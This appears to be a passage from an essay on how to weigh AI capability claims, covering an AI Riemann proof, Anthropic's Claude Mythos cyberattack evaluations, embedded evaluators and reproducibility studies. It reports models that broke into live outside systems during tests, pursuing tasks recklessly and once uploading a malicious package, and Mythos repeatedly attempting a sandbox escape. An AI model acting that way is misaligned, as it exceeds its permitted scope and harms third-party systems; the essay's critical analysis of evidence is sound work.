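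In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that it is wrong to call the result a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and it must give them insight. As in the dispute over whether language models "reason," the two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about a word. Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, the hypothesis may still lack a proof, but the Lean check is just as good a reason to believe that it's true. They are right that mathematicians want more than a yes or no. A famous problem is valuable largely for the methods people invent while trying to solve it. In early September, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil that problem as a source of further ideas.

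It is also too early to say how original the Riemann proof is. According to Torres, one number theorist told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof could still contain major new ideas, or its novelty could lie mainly in combining old ones, as with the August result on groups. Lean checks only whether each step is valid, so specialists will have to judge the proof's originality by comparing it with earlier papers, which is much harder before anyone has written it up clearly.

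The phrase "AI solved it" also covers very different amounts of human work. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge, an expert in the field, guided Claude for months. Price, who helped solve several Erdős problems, says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from chatbots. He has the chatbots check one another's work, and then he and Barreto look for a mathematician willing to read the result. A result reached with months of expert guidance is good evidence of what a model can do with an expert. Judging what it can do alone would require the prompts, the failed attempts and a record of who suggested what, none of which are included in a finished proof.

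## Claims about a model outsiders cannot use: Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at attacking software to release to the public. Only organizations that Anthropic chose could use the model, so skeptics without access could not test it themselves, as they could rerun the checks on the Riemann proof. Most of its findings were also secret because they were unfixed security flaws. People with access later confirmed that it found real flaws and could attack weakly defended networks. The evidence that it was far ahead of other models is strong for building attacks but weak for finding flaws.

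### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, claimed that Mythos had discovered high-severity vulnerabilities in the thousands, with at least some in each of the major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

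The test results are in two documents published on the same day: *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). They compare Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 | Known flaws, and no outer browser defenses |
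| Taking full control of programs from about 1,000 open-source projects | 0 | 10 | One run from each of about 7,000 starting points |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (the CyberGym benchmark) | 67% | 83% | One try at each of 1,507 tasks |

The "thousands" of vulnerabilities were mostly the model's own count. By launch, hired security professionals had checked 198 reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, if this agreement held for the remaining findings, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. But the team sends the most severe findings for review first, so the 198 weren't a random sample.

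Anthropic also reported results that made the model look less impressive. The run in which Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. In the system card, Anthropic described several early claims by its own staff, who had full access to the model, that Mythos had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than the staff had thought.

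### Two bugs behind most of the Firefox successes

The day after the announcement, Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the Firefox test was much easier than a real attack. Browsers open web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage if an attacker takes over a page. Anthropic's test left the sandbox out, as both documents disclosed. The 72% success rate (181 out of 250) therefore doesn't measure how often Mythos could take over someone's computer through Firefox. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the podcaster Rob Wiblin for repeating the figure without these conditions.

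The same post describes a second weakness, which Anthropic had reported in the system card. Each trial started from one of 50 groups of crashes, but nearly every successful exploit used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs and repeated the test, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. However, *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of that part of the card, also gives the rate of at least partial success, meaning that the model could control how the program crashed. That rate barely changed, from 84.0% with the two bugs to 85.2% without them.

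The 72% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos could exploit a typical flaw. It is still good evidence of progress, because Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and almost never succeeded. Picking the most useful bugs from a large collection is also part of the skill, since an attacker needs only one way in.

Skeptics also disagreed with Anthropic about the size of the improvement. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, described a gain of 16 percentage points on a benchmark as solid but incremental. On CyberGym, a gain of that size roughly halved the failure rate, from 33% to 17%. But all the flaws in that benchmark were already known, so it can't measure how well the model finds new ones.

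### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic gains from such claims. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that model releases are advertising, and suggests that Anthropic may have been building excitement for a model that wasn't ready before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, called the project "a fantastic PR move." He said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

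Wiblin had argued that withholding the model cost Anthropic a great deal of potential income. The forum post replies that he gave no basis for his estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic did give up some income, and it promised partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay. It also said that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. None of this shows the company's motive, since a model that isn't for sale can still attract investors. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a restricted release of a similar model. That would make sense if the danger was real, but also if the publicity was valuable.

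The case for keeping the flaws themselves secret is much stronger. More than 99% of them were unpatched at launch, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic partly made up for the secrecy by publishing hashes of some of its secret reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and a changed file would no longer match it. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of notifying the software's makers. Readers could then check the report against its hash to confirm that Anthropic had it in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, readers can't tell from the hash what is in the file, which could even be empty.

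Patching went slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the company's public count, quoted in Openwall (2026). A shortage of people explains much of this gap, though Schneier found it suspicious. Someone has to check each finding before Anthropic sends it, and volunteers maintain many of the projects. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to a passage from the company's May update reproduced on longform.social. About five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings and calculated that 9.8% of all findings had reached a maintainer. The slow pace left outsiders with few findings to examine, though it doesn't mean the findings were false.

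By May, reviewers had checked a much larger sample, and the model's severity ratings looked less reliable. Anthropic reported that six outside security firms, with some help from its own staff, had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical, much lower than the 89% agreement on severity in April would suggest. Even so, the more than a thousand confirmed serious vulnerabilities strongly support the claim that Mythos could find them in large numbers.

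### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is the most useful outside measurement, because this UK government body gave several companies' models the same tests. Some were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

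The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to do it. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on a second network that simulated industrial equipment, but it got stuck in that network's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

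Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Similarly, outside testers quoted in the system card reported that Mythos found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

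A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the first network could be luck, but no model had finished the second network before.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute had estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and, soon after, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, so the jump in ability was real but not unique to Anthropic.

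### What software maintainers found

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had one of the best results. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mythos found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April, it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It also published a sample of the bug reports earlier than usual so that others could judge their quality.

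Mozilla rates a bug by the type of crash it causes and generally doesn't build an exploit to test it, so a high rating doesn't mean that someone could break into Firefox with that bug alone. Attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get past the browser's layers of protection. In its logs, Mozilla saw the model make many attempts at one kind of sandbox escape that an earlier redesign had blocked.

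Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved tools for the increase. It had already found many flaws with Opus 4.6, and its monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. To separate the two causes, Mozilla would have to run Opus 4.6 and Mythos with the same tools on the same code and publish the counts. Its results are good evidence that Mythos is useful, but they don't show how much of the increase was due to the model.

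The developers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, had a very different experience. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes that he never received the access he had been promised, so someone else ran a scan for the project. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing," but noted that he could speak only about curl.

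SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others saw the result mainly as evidence of curl's strong security. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone. But other flaws probably remained. Researchers reported more suspected problems while Stenberg was writing his post, and by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during 2026. He doesn't say how many of them were in the code that Mythos scanned. The scan may also have been less thorough than Anthropic's own searches, such as the thousand runs on OpenBSD. The result is fair evidence against the idea that Mythos finds serious flaws in any code it scans, but it can't show that the thousands of findings elsewhere were exaggerated.

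A second scan shows how much a scanner's measured accuracy depends on what people count as a vulnerability. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, without naming the model behind them. The developers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So 91% of the reports identified something worth fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which had recently become stricter. Anthropic's 90.6% came from security firms that judged findings in many projects, and the maintainers of those projects might have accepted fewer of them.

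### The same flaws, given to cheaper models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, inexpensive models on some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort's company, AISLE, runs a competing system for finding vulnerabilities. All eight models recognized a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD when he gave them the faulty function and some background. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully, and another declared the code safe.

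Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that giving the models the vulnerable piece of code removes most of the difficulty. Mythos had to search entire projects. False alarms are also a problem. When Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs.

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and ten are flawed. A model that catches all ten but also flags two thirds of the sound functions will produce 6,660 false alarms, or 666 for every real flaw. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because a repaired function looks much like the faulty one. But someone would still have to sort through the alarms, or build a system to do it.

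Fort acknowledges that the experiment didn't test whether small models could find and exploit a flaw on their own. None of them came up with Mythos's solution to the hardest part of the FreeBSD exploit, though several proposed alternatives, which he didn't test. AISLE's earlier record is better evidence for his argument. Since mid-2025 it had used a range of models to find more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables likewise said that companies without Mythos could find plenty of flaws with models already on the market.

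Anthropic had said much the same in April. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, but was far worse at exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The critics mainly tested whether models could find flaws, so their results barely challenge Anthropic's stronger claim about exploits. The results do weaken the impression, encouraged by the launch announcement, that finding so many flaws required Mythos.

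### Wider access and real break-ins

Access widened over the year. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August, it made the next version available in its security product, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since October, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for access to its most capable models. Other developers were catching up. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that a researcher used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, to discover new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread.

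Some models attacked real systems by mistake. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. UK government testers reported a separate incident. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models.

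These incidents provide evidence that the simulations couldn't, because nobody had built the targets for a test. They show that current models can get into at least some live systems without a person choosing the target. They don't show how well defended those systems were, or how often models fail against others like them. The models didn't have to escape from a sandbox, because the error had already given them internet access. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which takes little technical skill and is better evidence of poor judgment than of hacking ability. Companies have little reason to invent such embarrassing stories, but outsiders still depend on the companies for most of the details.

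### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff members | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
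| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Control over reports | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR works inside Anthropic by agreement with the company.

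The lack of a veto matters because a company that can block reports could publish only the favorable ones. Readers would not know how many unfavorable reports existed, even if each published one was accurate. Redactions are less damaging, but they can remove the evidence for a conclusion, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A delay does more harm when people need the findings to decide, for example, whether to use a new model. An agreed scope can also keep an evaluator from looking into a problem that nobody anticipated.

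Embedded evaluators could still settle questions like those about Mythos without publishing dangerous details. They could give Mythos and its rivals the same tools, budget and unexamined code, and ask maintainers to judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. For each model, the published report would need only the number of confirmed flaws, the number of false alarms and the cost.

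## Which credibility signals track real capability

A credibility signal is informative only if it is more likely to appear when a claim is true than when it is false. A company will probably announce its claim confidently either way, so the announcement is weak evidence. Passing an outside test is much stronger evidence if a false claim would usually fail it.

### How much a signal should change your mind

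Suppose 200 of 1,000 capability claims are true, so a claim picked at random has a 20% chance of being true. Suppose also that a well-known researcher has praised 120 of the true claims (60%) and 400 of the 800 false ones (50%). A true claim is then 1.2 times as likely to be praised as a false one. Of the 520 praised claims, 120 are true, so the researcher's praise raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to only about 23%.

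Suppose outside testers confirm the same 120 true claims but only 24 of the false ones (3%). A true claim is then 20 times as likely to be confirmed as a false one, and 120 of the 144 confirmed claims (83%) are true. Since the same number of true claims receive praise, confirmation is the better signal only because fewer false claims receive it.

Statisticians call the 1.2 and the 20 likelihood ratios. To use one, you convert the starting probability to odds and multiply. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.25 × 20 = 5, which is odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. You can multiply in the ratios for more signals only if the signals are independent. Ten endorsements with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise the probability from 20% to 61% if all ten people had examined the claim separately. If nine of them were repeating the first, it should rise only to 23%.

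### The cases side by side

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI claims in general. The disputes over particular systems at least show which way each signal pointed.

| Signal | Where it pointed the right way | Where it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | AI models' accidental break-ins to live systems | The perceptron's 1958 press show; Watson on *Jeopardy!* |
| Peer review | The MYCIN study; the Swedish mammography trial | *Nature*'s AlphaChip paper, on beating simulated annealing (still in dispute) |
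| Benchmark score | Ranking models by general ability | 97% on SWE-bench Verified; Llama 4's Arena rating |
| Expert endorsement | Nine mathematicians on OpenAI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture | Kahng's commentary on AlphaChip, which *Nature* retracted |
| Critic's standing | Bloom on the ten "unsolved" Erdős problems | Minsky and Papert on layered networks |
| Financial interest, as a reason for doubt | IBM's claims for Watson | Epic's figures for its second sepsis model, which held up |
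| Users' reports | Mozilla on Mythos | Programmers in METR's first trial |
| Open code | The Riemann proof | AlphaChip, which lost to annealing on public designs |
| Independent replication | Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model | The 2023 AlphaChip study, which left out pre-training |
| Test fixed in advance | MYCIN's blinded ratings | Apple's river crossings, some of them impossible |
| Randomized trial | METR's first trial | METR's second trial, which probably understated the speedup |
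| Formal check | The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs | ChatGPT's Lean proof about a polynomial, which hid an error in the original argument |

Every signal misled somebody at least once, but for different reasons. Demonstrations, endorsements and users' reports misled people because they can easily appear without the capability. A programmer may enjoy working with AI, for example, whether or not it saves time. Randomized trials and formal checks mostly misled people who misunderstood what had been tested. Lean did verify a proof about the polynomial, but not the one ChatGPT had started from. METR's second trial measured only the tasks that developers were willing to hand over. Checking whether the tested claim is the announced one is worthwhile when the signal is strong, but a weak signal won't help much even if the two match perfectly.

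A company will praise its product whether or not it works, so its praise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and readers can mostly ignore it. But the company's financial interest isn't a reason to think the product fails. Epic had the same interest in both of its sepsis models, and independent testers contradicted its figures for the first and confirmed them for the second.

You can't get likelihood ratios by counting the entries in the table, because disputed claims are not a random sample. Suppose journals publish 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. Critics dispute 5% of the true ones and half of the false ones, which gives 40 true claims and 100 false ones. Someone who studied only the disputes would conclude that 71% of the journals' claims were false, when the real figure is 20%. The table also omits false claims that nobody challenged, which makes the signals they had look more reliable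 than they are. And disputes with a clear ending are easier to write about, which biases the table toward signals that produce clear endings, such as formal proof.

### What happened when researchers reran published work

Surveys that cover every paper of a certain kind avoid much of this problem. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), a well-known example, examined 18 papers on neural recommender systems, which suggest films or products, from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. The researchers could rerun seven of the systems with reasonable effort, and simple methods often outperformed six of them once properly tuned. One such method finds people with similar tastes and recommends what they liked. On one dataset, recommending the same popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for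 the neural network. The paper that introduced the network didn't include this comparison.

A larger study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 neural recommenders. These results describe the field before 2019, but a later study suggests the problem persisted. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, got the code running for five of 13 recent papers on recommenders designed to infer what a user wants. All five models lost to at least one traditional method. In at least two of the original papers, the researchers had fixed an important setting for some of the competing models instead of searching for its best value.

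The main conference on recommender systems responded by opening a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) count 51 papers in the track by 2025. They credit it with better documentation, though most of the studies still rely on the same few datasets and measures.

Weak baselines were just as common in physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Standard software can solve these equations faster if it is allowed a larger error. Suppose it takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1% and half a second to reach 1%, while a neural network takes one second to reach 1%. At the same error, the network is half as fast as the software, but it looks 100 times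 faster if its time is compared with the software's 100-second run.

Of the 82 articles that McGreivy and Hakim found, 76 claimed to beat a standard method. In 60 of those 76, the comparison was unfair because the two methods had different accuracy or because a much better standard method existed. McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the studies against stronger standard methods, which won in seven. They chose mostly well-known articles on simpler problems, so that proportion may not hold elsewhere. Still, since 93% of the articles reported a win, readers could learn almost nothing from a reported win. Articles with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speedup was a reason for more suspicion.

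A fair baseline doesn't help if the test data has leaked, meaning that information from the test got into the training data, much like contamination in language models. In one of the recommender papers, Shehzad and colleagues found that leakage affected 17,290 of 23,566 users. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites reports of such errors affecting 329 papers in 17 scientific fields. The version published in 2023 gives 294 papers. Princeton University's running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list includes only fields in which somebody had looked for errors and found them, so these totals aren't error rates.

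Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Every paper that claimed complex machine learning was much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do meaningfully better. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers, which is all that most reviewers do.

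### Peer review, open code and replication in numbers

Reviewers miss most errors, even those visible in the manuscript. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors researchers had planted in manuscripts. Suppose reviewers accept every sound paper and catch the fatal error in 30% of unsound ones. A sound paper is then 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as an unsound one (1 ÷ 0.7), so acceptance would raise the probability that a claim is sound from 20% to 26%. The actual ratio could be higher or lower, because real reviewers also reject sound papers and reject unsound ones for reasons unrelated to the fatal error, but it is hard to see how it could get near 20.

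Releasing code has become too common to tell you much. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used AI agents to check 100 random papers from a leading machine-learning conference, and could get code for 87 of them. Suppose 20 of the 100 papers were right. Even if all 20 came with code, knowing that a paper had code would raise its chance of being right from 20% to only 23%. Only eight papers had code that, by the agents' assessment, produced every result they traced. Complete code might be a much better signal because it is so rare, but the audit didn't test whether those eight papers were more often correct. For commercial systems, outsiders also can't confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out.

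Replication is stronger evidence, but a success should count for more than a failure. One researcher tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code and succeeded with 63.5%. *Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, adds that the rate rose to 85% when the original researchers helped. Many of the failures therefore came from missing details, not from false claims.

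AI agents now make replication much cheaper, but the agents often fail. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 conference papers, with one result to reproduce from each. The best agent reproduced the result for 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, and no agent did so for more than 15% of those without code. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents usually stopped early. In a much larger public challenge, participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 23% of the papers had at least one claim that the automated judging marked as false or contested. Teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some refutations turned out to be wrong.

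Suppose an agent reproduces half of all sound results and 2% of unsound ones. A success is then 25 times as likely for a sound result as for an unsound one, but a failure is only about twice as likely for an unsound result as for a sound one (98% against 50%). So one good replication can nearly settle a question, while a failed one usually leads to a dispute over who ran the experiment badly.

### Experts who expected too little

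Experts' doubts can be as unreliable as their praise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Experts gave 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3%. That same year Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, settled the terms of a bet on the question. Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, put the chance at 8% or less, and Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

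The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result is moderate evidence that the experts understood the situation better. It doesn't prove that the superforecasters' forecast was bad, since things with a 2.3% chance do happen. But the superforecasters also did badly on other AI questions in the same tournament. They gave only a 9.3% chance to the progress that models made on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 7.2% to the progress on MMLU, while the experts gave 21.4% and 25%. These misses aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models probably caused all of them.

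The forecasts also went out of date. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system finished one point short of gold. Anyone who quoted the 2022 probabilities after that was making the mistake Bowman calls underclaiming.

Other predictions were too optimistic. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2017 that it was achievable "right now." Robotaxis now carry passengers in some cities, but they arrived years later than these claims implied. Both men ran companies that sold the technology. The subject may also matter, because a model can train on millions of mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, while a car has to handle rare events that nobody thought to include in its training.

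### Choosing between experts you can't follow

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

In the AlphaChip dispute, most of this evidence doesn't distinguish the two sides. Both have excellent qualifications, and both answered objections at length. Google wanted its method to look good, and Markov worked for a company that sells competing tools. A reader without training could still notice that the San Diego group answered with new experiments, including some that came out in Google's favor. This is a useful sign because someone who only wants to win has little reason to publish such results. Lawsen's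 correction of the token estimate in the argument over Apple's puzzles is a similar sign. Both are signs of honesty, but they don't show that an expert is right.

Goldman argued that agreement among a guru's followers adds no evidence if they would believe whatever the guru said. Much of what happened to neural networks after 1969 fits this pattern, because people cited Minsky and Papert's conjecture as though they had checked it. Agreement among the programs that checked the Riemann proof does add evidence, because several of them were written independently and a mistake in one would not have caused the same mistake in the others.

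Goldman thought past record could be especially helpful because a layperson can often check it. Someone who doesn't understand how an astronomer predicts an eclipse can still see whether it happens. Records help in judging people who make many predictions of the same kind, but they help less with technology that keeps changing. Seven months after an OpenAI executive wrongly announced solutions to ten Erdős problems, the company announced a real disproof of a more famous conjecture. Anyone who judged the second announcement by the first would have wrongly dismissed the second. Qualifications can also mislead. Barreto was an undergraduate when he and Price got a solution to Problem 728 from a chatbot.

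The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered another guide in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The people who built guidance systems had doubts because they knew how much could go wrong. People who were committed to the missiles but hadn't built them were the most confident. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or preferred other weapons had the most doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

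Watson for Oncology fits this pattern well, since IBM's internal slides were far more critical of the system than its sales staff and some customers were. OpenAI's August mathematics results also fit, if Fournier-Facio was right that the company's mathematicians were more careful about credit than its publicists. Other cases don't fit. The Google researchers who built AlphaChip were among its most confident defenders, and Anthropic's staff overestimated what Mythos had contributed to their research, although they had full access to it.

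The trough is therefore a reason to prefer an engineer's account to a salesperson's, but not to assume that the engineer has enough doubts. It also describes people's certainty, not their accuracy. Angela Collier was far removed from the Riemann proof and very doubtful about it, but the proof was correct.

### How journalists frame AI claims

Most people hear about capability claims from journalists, whose tone depends a lot on whom they quote. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analyzed 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* ran between July 2021 and June 2022. They counted a source as "invested" if the person had a stake in the product being discussed, so university researchers talking about their own systems were included.

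| People cited | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested people | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The choice of sources may not cause all of this difference, because a reporter covering a new product is more likely to call the makers than one covering police surveillance. The study also didn't check whether the articles' claims were true, so it can't show which group was more accurate. An article with no invested sources could be too negative. Readers can still use the table as a practical guide. If every source in a story has a stake in the product, the story's enthusiasm is little better as evidence than a press release.

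Most of the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied contained no hype, though they had expected they might find a lot. Complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand predictions, and 53% of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings. The period they studied ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the complaints described the systems of the time fairly, and one was about Watson, but the disappointed tone was badly misleading about what was coming.

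Coverage in other countries has similar weaknesses, according to research that Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) review in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*. Chinese reports on ChatGPT relied repeatedly on technology companies and their executives. Leading newspapers in the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands rarely questioned the assumption that AI will change society. Twenty articles that quote the same three executives give a reader at most three separate signals, and probably fewer.

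*AI Perception vs. Reality* reports a survey of AI researchers in which 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality. The chapter, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired, treats this as a sign that people overestimate AI. But the question didn't ask whether people overestimate or underestimate it, and only 36% of those surveyed chose to answer this part.

### Do these signals amount to a criterion?

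The stronger signals all come from a claim passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this a severe test. Passing one might serve as a criterion for capability claims, despite Laudan's doubts about any general test for science. This is a stricter standard than Popper's falsifiability, which requires only that a claim could fail.

This criterion is useful because it applies equally to a chatbot, a cancer adviser and a proof, though the test differs by field. Doctors can randomize patients, and mathematicians can run a proof checker. The criterion also applies to claims that AI can't do something. Apple's finding about the Tower of Hanoi survived a test that ruled out the main alternative explanation for the models' failure, but most of its finding about river crossings did not hold up. By the same criterion, IBM's agreement studies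 were weak evidence, since Watson could have done well in them while giving bad advice.

The main objection is that plenty of true claims haven't passed a severe test yet. Thais defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. By that definition, a claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis would have been hype until someone checked the proof, even if the proof was correct all along. Most of Anthropic's claims about Mythos, including the ones outsiders later confirmed, would also have been hype in April 2026, when the evidence was secret. A criterion like this measures how much support a claim has today, so anyone who uses it to decide which claims are true will make many of the mistakes Bowman warned about.

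Experts can also disagree about whether a test was severe, as they did over the 2023 replication of AlphaChip. An outsider can't tell who was right from a definition of severity. Someone has to rerun the disputed parts, as the San Diego group eventually did. Whoever decides which tests count also gains authority over everyone else, and Gieryn would have expected scientists to compete for it.

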